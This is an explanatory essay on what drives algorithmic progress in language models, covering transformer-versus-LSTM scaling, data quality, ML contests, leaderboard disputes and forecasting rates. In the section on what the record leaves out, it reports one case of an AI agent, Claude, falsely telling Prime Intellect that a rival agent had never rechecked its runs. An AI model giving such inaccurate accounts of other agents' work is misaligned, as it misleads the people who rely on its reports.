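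Each improvement alone raised efficiency by a factor of less than 2, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. The team built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Based on the product of the individual gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. An old component can perform poorly in a modern network partly because it doesn't fit the other components, so an ablation overestimates how much its replacement contributed.

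The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted through many training runs, and individual runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading language model design before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual gains together.

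Other improvements don't account for the difference either. Gundlach and colleagues take rough factors from earlier research of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their network for each token), up to 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives at most about 76, far below 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

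The missing factor may come from improvements whose value depends on the scale of the training run. To test this, the team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. It then fitted a curve to the best loss each type reached for a given amount of compute C, after subtracting 1.9 for the loss no model can remove:

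- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Retro transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. At 10^16 FLOPs, the formula gives it a remaining loss of 74.9 × (10^16)^(−0.089), or 2.82. Setting the LSTM's formula equal to 2.82 and solving for C gives 1.4 × 10^17 FLOPs, so the LSTM needs 14 times as much compute to do equally well. The same calculation at larger scales gives:

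| Transformer's compute (FLOPs) | Remaining loss | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same in every row.

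If everyone had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2017 and nobody had invented anything afterwards, the measured advantage over an LSTM would still have risen from 280 to 1,300 as training runs grew from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of growing compute, which keeps increasing the benefit of one old invention.

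The second such improvement corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following the team's formula would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the DeepMind team that built the Chinchilla model found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. Its rule of thumb was about 20 tokens of text per weight, whereas GPT-3 had used about 1.7.

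The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's barely mattered in small runs, which is probably one reason the mistake lasted two years. Using the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, it saves a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOPs, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. By this account, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction supplied most of the progress up to 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | Share of logarithmic gain |
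|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller components | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The total is still below 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which could reflect data, other omitted innovations or errors in either estimate. The abstract for the version of the study presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives a total of 6,930, about twice as high, with nearly the same share coming from the two scale-dependent changes.

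### How far the curves can stretch

The transformer's gain of 352 is an extrapolation. The experiments used up to about 10^17 or 10^18 FLOPs, and the 2023 figure is for runs roughly 100,000 times larger than the LSTM experiments. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this "heroically extrapolating", and small changes in the fitted slopes have large effects. If the gap between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485 instead of 3,360, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would be 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10^16 FLOPs.

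LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found little comparable work on LSTMs. They acknowledge that much more tuning might make LSTMs scale better. Careful tuning of old film-rating models and optimizers erased many of the gains credited to new ones. Tuning LSTMs probably wouldn't erase the transformer's entire advantage, since the transformer was already well ahead at small scale, but it could greatly change a figure that depends on the slope.

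The line between fixed and growing gains is also less firm than the table suggests. The team treats the newer transformer components as equally useful at every scale because the modern and retro versions have nearly the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089. But if that difference persisted over a million-fold increase in compute, it would almost double the modern version's advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point about mixture-of-experts models, citing two estimates of gains that grow with compute, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOPs and one of 20-fold at 10^20, in place of a fixed factor of 2.

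Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested scale dependence at somewhat larger sizes. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each and measured how quickly each variant reached the baseline's final loss:

| Change | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
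| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention shares some of the calculation among attention heads, and sparse attention skips many of the comparisons between tokens. Both made the smaller model less efficient but did almost no harm to the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that both techniques' benefits appear at larger scale. However, the published numbers are not quite consistent, because both variants ended with a lower loss than the baseline on the larger model, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

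Sanderson and colleagues class the first three changes as independent of scale, yet the gains from normalization and rotary encoding shrank as the model grew. With only two model sizes and short training runs, it is hard to tell whether this is a trend. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.65 and 1.92 for the combination, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80, so improvements do not always overlap strongly.

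FlashAttention removes no FLOPs, so its gain by this measure is about 1, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

### A contest in which only the data changes

None of these experiments varied the training text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which only the training text differs between entries. Entrants select text from 240 trillion tokens of web pages or, in a second track, add text of their own. They then train a standard model with a fixed recipe, and 53 tests measure its performance. The contest has five sizes, with models ranging from 412 million to 6.9 billion weights.

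The organisers ran 416 experiments to build a strong first entry, testing one choice at a time. These scores are averages over 22 of the tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Choice | Weaker option | Stronger option |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from web pages (1.4 billion weights) | Ready-made extracts, 20.7 | Better extraction software, 24.5 |
| Filtering for quality (1.4 billion weights) | Basic rules only, 27.5 | A simple trained classifier as well, 30.2 |
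| Examples of good text for the classifier (6.9 billion weights) | Wikipedia, 35.7 | Instructions and plain-language explanations, 41.0 |
| Share of pages kept (6.9 billion weights) | Top 20%, 38.7 | Top 10%, 41.0 |

These are ordinary engineering decisions, and some of them matter a lot. The classifier is a basic tool that judges pages by their words and word pairs. Choosing better training examples for it raised the score by 5.3 points, while the more sophisticated filters the organisers tried did worse than the basic one.

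Data improvements can interfere with one another, just as changes to a model can. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources to C4, an older web dataset, raised the trained model's score by 2.2 points. Adding the same sources to the organisers' best filtered web text lowered the score by 1.2 points. Someone studying only C4 would have counted those sources as an improvement, but they were only making up for C4's poor filtering.

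The organisers' final model scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. But the comparison probably overstates the value of the data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per weight, nearly 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. Developers train small models for this long because small models are cheaper to run, even though the extra training compute yields relatively little improvement. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the contest's results as showing that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other.

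The ranking of ten datasets on the smallest model predicted their ranking on a model with 6.9 billion weights fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. At 2.8 billion weights, the correlation was 0.98. Entrants could therefore find better datasets without paying for large runs. But filtering may help less at the frontier. Forethought cites a study in which its benefits shrank as compute grew, until using all the text was best.

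### Is most of it data?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training text explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, whose architecture and training set-up are almost the same as those of Llama 2, a much weaker model from two years earlier. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics problems, code and exam-style questions. Qwen3's developers also used more text, however. Millidge admits to having little hard evidence but proposes a good test, which is to train old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

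In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of that test. They paired each of seven published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each of seven public datasets from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOPs. A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so they compared the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions instead. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one improved it 3.7-fold.

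If the gains were independent, the two changes together would give a gain of about 44-fold. The measured joint gain was only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han conclude that data and recipes hardly interact, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores don't have to multiply in compute, and here they clearly don't.

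Data's share of the credit therefore depends on whether the dataset or the recipes changed first. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied 92% of the joint gain if the dataset changed first and 52% if it changed last, for a Shapley average of 72%. Data contributed more than the recipes in either order, but the recipes supplied nearly half the gain when the dataset changed last.

The results also depend on the choice of test. Training on the Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, gave worse results than training on the much smaller 2019 dataset, probably because little of that material helps with general-knowledge questions. Patel and Han expect different results on programming tests. They also point out that many changes to model recipes were valuable because they kept large runs from failing, a benefit that a small experiment cannot measure.

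Differences between the studies help reconcile these results with the transformer's 72% share. Patel and Han started in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the largest architectural gain came before the period they studied. Gundlach and colleagues started with LSTMs and used the same training text throughout, so they couldn't have found a gain from data. The two studies also used different kinds of tests. Training on exam-style text can greatly improve a model's answers to exam questions but do little to improve its predictions of Wikipedia text, the kind of test behind the 22,000-fold estimate.

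How much credit goes to new methods and how much to engineering therefore depends largely on the starting date. Most of the reconstructed gain since 2012 comes from a new architecture, although the second-largest item, the Chinchilla correction, was tuning. The largest measured gains since 2019 come from collecting and filtering text, which is engineering.

Byrnes roughly divides language-model progress into five kinds: changes to the core learning algorithm, ways of handling longer texts, optimizations that make the same arithmetic run faster, better data, and new abilities that efficiency doesn't measure. Byrnes thinks changes to the core algorithm, excluding the transformer itself, have contributed perhaps a 10-fold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. The optimizations can't keep compounding, because a chip can't exceed its theoretical maximum speed.

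Byrnes then applies this to the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching the largest GPT-2:

| Source of saving | Byrnes's guess | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. Byrnes chose the other figures to show that a plausible combination reaches 600, and says somebody should check them by experiment.

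### Reinforcement learning and inference

All these estimates cover only pretraining, but much of the recent improvement came from later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a pretrained model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is how developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, and say the pace of pretraining progress therefore matters less than it used to.

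Nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Forethought suspects that the gain grows with compute, because reinforcement learning strengthens a model's successes, and small models often can't solve any of the problems by themselves. A clean experiment would be difficult, since the result also depends on the earlier pretraining and data.

An algorithm's effect on inference, the running of a finished model, has to be measured separately from its effect on training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but these models cost much more to run. Multi-query attention does little for training efficiency, but in the original tests it made one stage of producing text 12 times faster.

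Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, is even harder to classify. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. This is a gain of more than 30-fold only if we leave out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT learned from.

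## How contest rules distort the evidence, and how the cases compare

Whether a contest's largest gain came from a new method depends heavily on what the contest let people change. The table compares the seven cases. MLPerf and AlgoPerf have separate rows because their rules are nearly opposite, and the last row covers a set of studies rather than a contest.

| Case | What the rules fixed | What they left free | Largest single gain | New method? |
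|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | Ratings and error measure | Model, blending, compute | Matrix factorization with biases, just over half the fall in error | Mostly adapted |
| ImageNet | Training images and scoring | Model, training recipe, ensembling, compute | AlexNet, 9.8 points ahead of the runner-up | No, an old architecture on a larger scale |
| CASP | Target proteins and deadline | Data, model, compute | AlphaFold 2, with a median score of 92.4 | Yes |
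| MLPerf, closed division | Model, optimizer, data | Chips, code, precision | 512 GPUs instead of 8, 14 times faster | No |
| AlgoPerf | Models, data, hardware | Optimizer and its settings | Distributed Shampoo, 28% less time | No, it dates from 2018 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Hardware, training text, target loss | Model, optimizer, code | N-gram hints, from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 | Debatable |
| ARC Prize and AI Mathematical Olympiad | Hidden problems, compute for answering | Pretrained models, training data and compute | ARC-AGI-2 score up from 24% to 91% in a year, through many changes at once | Unclear, but probably mostly engineering |
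| Language-model pretraining | Test text, and in some studies training text | Architecture, optimizer, compute | LSTM to transformer, an extrapolated 352-fold | Yes |

New methods did best in CASP, which restricts entrants least, and in the pretraining studies, which cover years before the transformer existed. The "no" for MLPerf is very weak evidence, because its closed division excludes most new methods. The answers for Netflix and ImageNet are more informative, because entrants could use any model they liked and the largest gains still came mainly from existing methods.

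### Rules decide which gains can appear

Contests that fix the training data hide progress in data. Everyone in the speedrun trains on the same text, so its 31-fold gain up to March 2026 includes almost no gain from better data. Hans Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that counting improvements in data since GPT-2 would raise the total from about 30-fold to about 300-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data would then account for 40% of the progress. The estimate is rough because it also includes gains from choosing a better amount of text and no longer repeating the same text many times. Gundlach thinks better text alone contributed a factor of 2 to 4, which would make its share between 17% and 29%. DataComp-LM has the opposite bias because participants can change only the data.

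In spring 2026 OpenAI ran a contest, Parameter Golf, that used the same collection of web text as the speedrun and the same eight H100 GPUs. Entrants had ten minutes to train a model, and its weights and code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. The entry with the lowest loss won. At 16 bits per weight, the smallest GPT-2 would take about 248 megabytes, so compression mattered. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights entries that reduced the precision of the weights after training. That wouldn't help a speedrun entry, because the clock has stopped by then. OpenAI's *Parameter Golf*, the contest's documentation, mentions a third variant, the NanoGPT Slowrun, which limits the amount of text.

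A limit on compute hides improvements that help only in larger runs, and may lead entrants to reject them. Gundlach finds no speedrun technique whose benefit clearly grows with scale. This is weak evidence that such techniques are rare, because entrants have no reason to look for them in a race that lasts a minute or two.

Short deadlines should favour borrowing, since a borrowed idea already works. Ordinary research typically takes several months to test each new idea, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a position paper from Kaggle (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025). The cases fit this explanation. DeepMind had two years between CASP rounds to redesign AlphaFold, and in the speedrun, which has no deadline, invention became more common after the first eight months. But nobody has run the same contest with two different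 deadlines, and speedrun entrants may have run out of ideas to borrow.

In response to complaints about deadlines, Sculley and colleagues say that combining a contest's entries afterwards has brought little or no improvement over the best ones. They conclude that entrants extract nearly everything the data can offer. The lack of improvement is good evidence that entrants made full use of the methods they had, but it can't show how well an undiscovered method would have done.

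### What the record leaves out

Contestants rarely report failed attempts. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI systems' contributions to such contests are biased towards successes. Reports of people's contributions have the same bias. Prime Intellect, unusually, published its failures. Its agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours to beat the human record by 60 steps. Leaving out failures doesn't change the shares of credit, which are based on the successes, but it makes progress look as if it took less effort than it did. The distortion is probably largest for inventions, because a new idea is more likely to fail than one that has already worked elsewhere.

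Some good ideas are missing from leaderboards because nobody tested them properly. Prime Intellect's agents often tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have dropped promising methods too early. They initially dropped SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, but their eventual record used it for part of the network. Skipping the retuning biases results against new methods, which are more likely to need new settings.

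Contest entrants can use outside research without doing it themselves. Bönisch and Losaria find that Kaggle entrants adopt new tools quickly and that some of these tools soon dominate the winners' write-ups. Contest results therefore understate how much research contributed to the gains, which makes engineering look more important to the whole field than it is.

The origin of an idea can also be hard to trace. "BigramHash" gives the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens. OpenAI credits a Parameter Golf entrant with adding it "from scratch", but the speedrun's record 62 had already introduced a "Bigram Hash Embedding". METR counts that record as an invention, although it combined an idea from 2017 with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

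Winners usually give the new idea too much credit in their own accounts, as Sapient did when it attributed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score to its two modules. Few winners run the ablations that would correct these accounts. When Prime Intellect removed components from its agents' best entry and readjusted some settings, it found that several components had been making the entry worse, and that removing them saved about 20 steps. A reader of the earlier version could easily have credited those components with its success. AI agents' accounts can be wrong too. Claude falsely told Prime Intellect that a rival agent, Codex, had never repeated its runs to check them.

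### Noise, leaks and overfitting

Small margins may be due to chance. If a program gets 80% of answers right on average, its score will typically vary by about 4 percentage points on a test of 100 examples, and by 0.4 on a test of 10,000. The winner of ImageNet in 2016 led by 0.04 points. At an error rate of 3% on 100,000 images, chance alone moves a score by about 0.05 points, so the top two programs could easily have finished in the opposite order. Testing both on the same images reduces the noise, but probably not by enough to show which was better.

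Noise exaggerates the merits of whatever won, whether that was a new method or better engineering, because a winner is more likely than other entrants to have been lucky. OpenAI guarded against this in Parameter Golf by requiring each new record to lower the loss by at least 0.005, equivalent to raising the probability of the right token by about 0.5%.

Leaks are more serious because they let entrants score well without solving the task. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest to find artificial "alien" signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers, so entrants could predict the answers from the files' timestamps. The artificial signals also used lower numerical precision than the background, which left a tiny but detectable difference. In an earthquake contest, a few teams found a research paper that described and graphed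 the hidden test data. An entrant who exploits such a leak can appear to have done clever feature engineering.

Scores can leak a test set's answers even if nobody sees the test. If an entrant changes the answer to one of 100 hidden puzzles and the score rises by a point, the new answer must be right. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the ARC Prize's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, and that they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

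This kind of overfitting has been rare on Kaggle, and most of the exceptions Roelofs and colleagues found were contests with obvious faults. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and its public and private parts weren't random samples of the same data. Another had 500 test examples and received 3,528 submissions, about seven per example. Large changes in rank between the public and private leaderboards can also be harmless, because many entries have such similar scores that a little noise can reorder them.

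This reassuring result doesn't cover contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test sets. A high score on an old public test may therefore come partly from memorization.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Contests that score entries once, on a hidden test set after the deadline, are much harder to game than a permanent leaderboard. Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard for chatbots, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one chatbot beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A chatbot with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

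*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Even if all versions are equally good, the highest of many noisy ratings will on average be above the true rating. In a live test, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

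They also simulated the advantage, but in one place the paper gives it as about 100 points from ten versions, and in another as about 50 points from 20. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy on private tests has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may use them. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap.

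A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for identical models. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a rating by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 copies would score about 14 points too high. A much larger gain requires versions that differ. LMArena thinks it is good if private testing helps a company find its best model, but the best model for Arena voters may not be the best for other purposes. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9% but did little for other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge.

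Neither side is neutral. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. Willison, an independent programmer, complained that LMArena's first response ignored the cherry-picking of scores. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. Whatever the size of the effect, a rating gained by luck reflects neither a better algorithm nor useful engineering.

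### The case for trusting contests

Sculley and colleagues argue that contests are nevertheless the most rigorous evidence available about modern AI systems. Organisers have spent years learning to stop deliberate cheating, and the same precautions prevent accidental leaks. All the teams work on a new task at the same time, so nobody can learn from published answers. Kaggle can also run entries on its own computers without internet access, and thousands of competitors have a reason to look for flaws.

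The best contests score entries against answers that don't exist while entrants are training their models. In one contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. In another, the organisers froze the entries for three months and then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime. Contest results can also apply outside the contest. Entrants improved predictions of how quickly RNA vaccines break down by 25% in four weeks, and the organisers confirmed that the winning models worked on much longer molecules.

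Sculley and colleagues have an obvious interest in promoting contests, but these are good reasons to trust a well-designed contest's scores over a company's own benchmark results. They don't justify trusting an explanation of what produced the scores, because they concern how well systems perform, and a leak-proof contest can still fail to separate the causes of a win. Sculley and colleagues also propose more studies that pool results from many contests, as medical researchers do with trials. Such studies would make both the scores and the explanations more reliable if organisers also ran ablations.

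### What carries over to frontier models

Muon is the clearest example of a contest idea that reached large-scale training, in models such as Kimi K2. How much it helps at that scale is less clear, because its measured advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., 2026) suggests that this is partly due to the usual form of weight decay.

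In many layers, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the model's output unchanged, so only the direction of the weight matrix matters. Weight decay keeps the matrix small, which indirectly controls how far each update turns it. Wen and colleagues propose Hyperball, which keeps the size of the matrix and of each update constant, so that the learning rate directly controls how far the matrix turns. With Hyperball, Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, compared with about 1.1 times without it.

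The same change made almost no difference on the speedrun's optimizer track, where Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, though Hyperball lowered the final loss very slightly. The contest, run on a model with 124 million weights, therefore missed an improvement that was useful on a model ten times larger. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found something similar for another change to Muon's weight decay. Carefully tuning the baseline removed about 90% of the reported gain in small models, but the share that remained grew from about 10% to 21% as the models became eight times larger.

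Other techniques work only at the scale of the contest. Gundlach reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, doesn't expect some of its techniques to scale, and suspects that finely tuned settings are among them. Changes tailored to the target loss most clearly fail to carry over, since a company that wants the best possible model doesn't stop at a fixed loss. But most of the progress on a second speedrun track, for a model with 350 million weights, came from scaling up techniques from the smaller track. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because frontier models are far larger.

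Even a gain that holds in large models may not survive later training. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with Muon and with AdamW, then trained them further on particular subjects, such as mathematics. They measured how well each model learned the new material and how much it forgot. Muon always had the lower loss after pretraining, but with enough pretraining text, the AdamW models did better after the further training. On one set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per weight in a model with 30 million weights, and at only 10 in a model with 600 million. This trend may not continue up to models the size of Kimi K2, but the speedrun could not have revealed the reversal at any size, because it ends with pretraining.

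## What the decomposition implies for forecasts

Studies of algorithmic progress disagree about its speed, and over several years the disagreement compounds into very different forecasts:

| Gain in compute efficiency per year | Measured on | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Small models, about the size of GPT-2 | 10-fold |
| 2.8-fold | Published language-model results from 2012 to 2023 | 170-fold |
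| 6-fold | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 7,800-fold |

The 1.6-fold rate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun and small pretraining experiments. It has the best-controlled evidence of the three, but it leaves out improvements that help only in larger runs.

The 2.8-fold annual rate is equivalent to Epoch AI's estimate that compute needs halve every eight months. It includes the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, which adds about 1.6-fold a year, based on Gundlach and colleagues' curves, if training compute grows fourfold a year.

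The 6-fold rate counts anything that raises test scores without more training compute, including better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### How the 6-fold estimate works

Models soon get nearly everything right on a typical benchmark, so no single test can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chose the values that best fitted the formula

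score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, three equal steps in capability raise a score from 5% to 27%, then to 73%, then to 95%, so steady gains in capability can look like no progress followed by a sudden jump.

On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. To separate algorithms from compute, the team used a second formula:

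C = k · ln F + b

F is training compute in FLOPs, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

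The result depends heavily on k. Using only the first Llama generation gives 5-fold a year, using only the second gives 4-fold, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year, which compounds over five years to anything from no gain to a gain of about 300 million-fold. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to 9-fold a year.

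The method also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which was not true of the transformer. A model that scores higher because it reasons for longer gets a higher b, although part of its gain comes from using extra compute when it answers.

A forecaster therefore has to apply each rate only to the measure it came from. On the benchmark scale, a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency adds only about 0.08 a year, roughly a quarter of the 0.3 that the team attributes to algorithms. A forecast of benchmark scores based on the speedrun's rate would have missed most of the recent improvement.

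### Falling prices are a different trend

A rate estimated from prices is easy to confuse with these. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares three well-known figures. Epoch AI's figure is that the training compute required halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, which is a halving every seven and a half months.

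The agreement is mostly a coincidence. The price-based estimate measures the cost of running a model, while Epoch AI's measures the cost of training one. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model is cheaper to run, but the large one still has to be trained first, at full cost.

Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware gains twice, for example when engineers adapt training to a new chip's less precise arithmetic.

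The ARC Prize shows how quickly running costs can fall. The 2026 contest winner spent at least 70 times less per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2 than the best system of late 2025, and scored far higher. A fall like this helps predict how soon an existing ability will become cheap enough to use widely, but is a poor guide to when the best models will gain a new one.

### Many small gains or a few large ones

Amodei calls the improvements that AI companies find "compute multipliers". Small ones (about 1.2-fold) are frequent, medium ones (about 2-fold) are occasional, and very large ones (about 10-fold) are rare. One 10-fold improvement has the same effect as nearly 13 small ones multiplied together, so a forecast depends on which kind contributes most of the total.

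Two fields could have the same forecast of a 170-fold gain over five years, one from 50 small improvements of about 1.11-fold each and the other from two breakthroughs of about 13-fold each. If discoveries arrive independently and at random, the first field will usually end up within a factor of about 2 of its forecast. The second has a 14% chance of no breakthroughs, and so no gain, and a 14% chance of at least four, for a gain of 30,000-fold or more. Extrapolating from the past average is therefore much safer in the first field, even though the two averages could look the same.

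Language models have progressed through both small changes and large jumps. The speedrun advanced mostly through small changes until the n-gram record, while the transformer accounts for most of the reconstructed gain in pretraining since 2012. The arrival of reasoning models was another jump. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn through the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. They chose the date to make the forecast look as bad as possible, so it is encouraging that the one-year forecast was only slightly off despite a major change in method.

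Nobody can reliably predict when a jump like the transformer will happen, but there are sometimes signs that one is possible. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Several researchers had already recognised that attention could carry information across long passages and make training easier to run in parallel. Such signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since many other promising ideas from those years did not lead to advances.

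Once a new method exists, researchers can test it at several sizes. Even small runs give some evidence that the transformer's lead over the LSTM would widen with scale, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

Forecasters can also check benchmark data for an acceleration in progress. In simulations, the *Rosetta Stone* method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. On the real data, it detected a 1.95-fold acceleration in about April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out. So either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

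### If the supply of compute stopped growing

According to the benchmark estimates, just over half of the frontier's annual improvement comes from algorithms. Ho and colleagues calculate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 a year if training compute stayed fixed. That assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same pace, and forecasters disagree sharply about whether they would.

Some think AI could speed up algorithmic progress even with a fixed stock of chips. Their argument has four premises:

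1. AI systems will soon be able to do nearly all the work of AI research.
2. Companies can run far more AI researchers than they can hire people.
3. More research effort improves algorithms fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
4. Researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by thinking harder and designing better experiments.

If all four are true, each improvement lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find the next improvement sooner. People call this a software-only intelligence explosion, or singularity.

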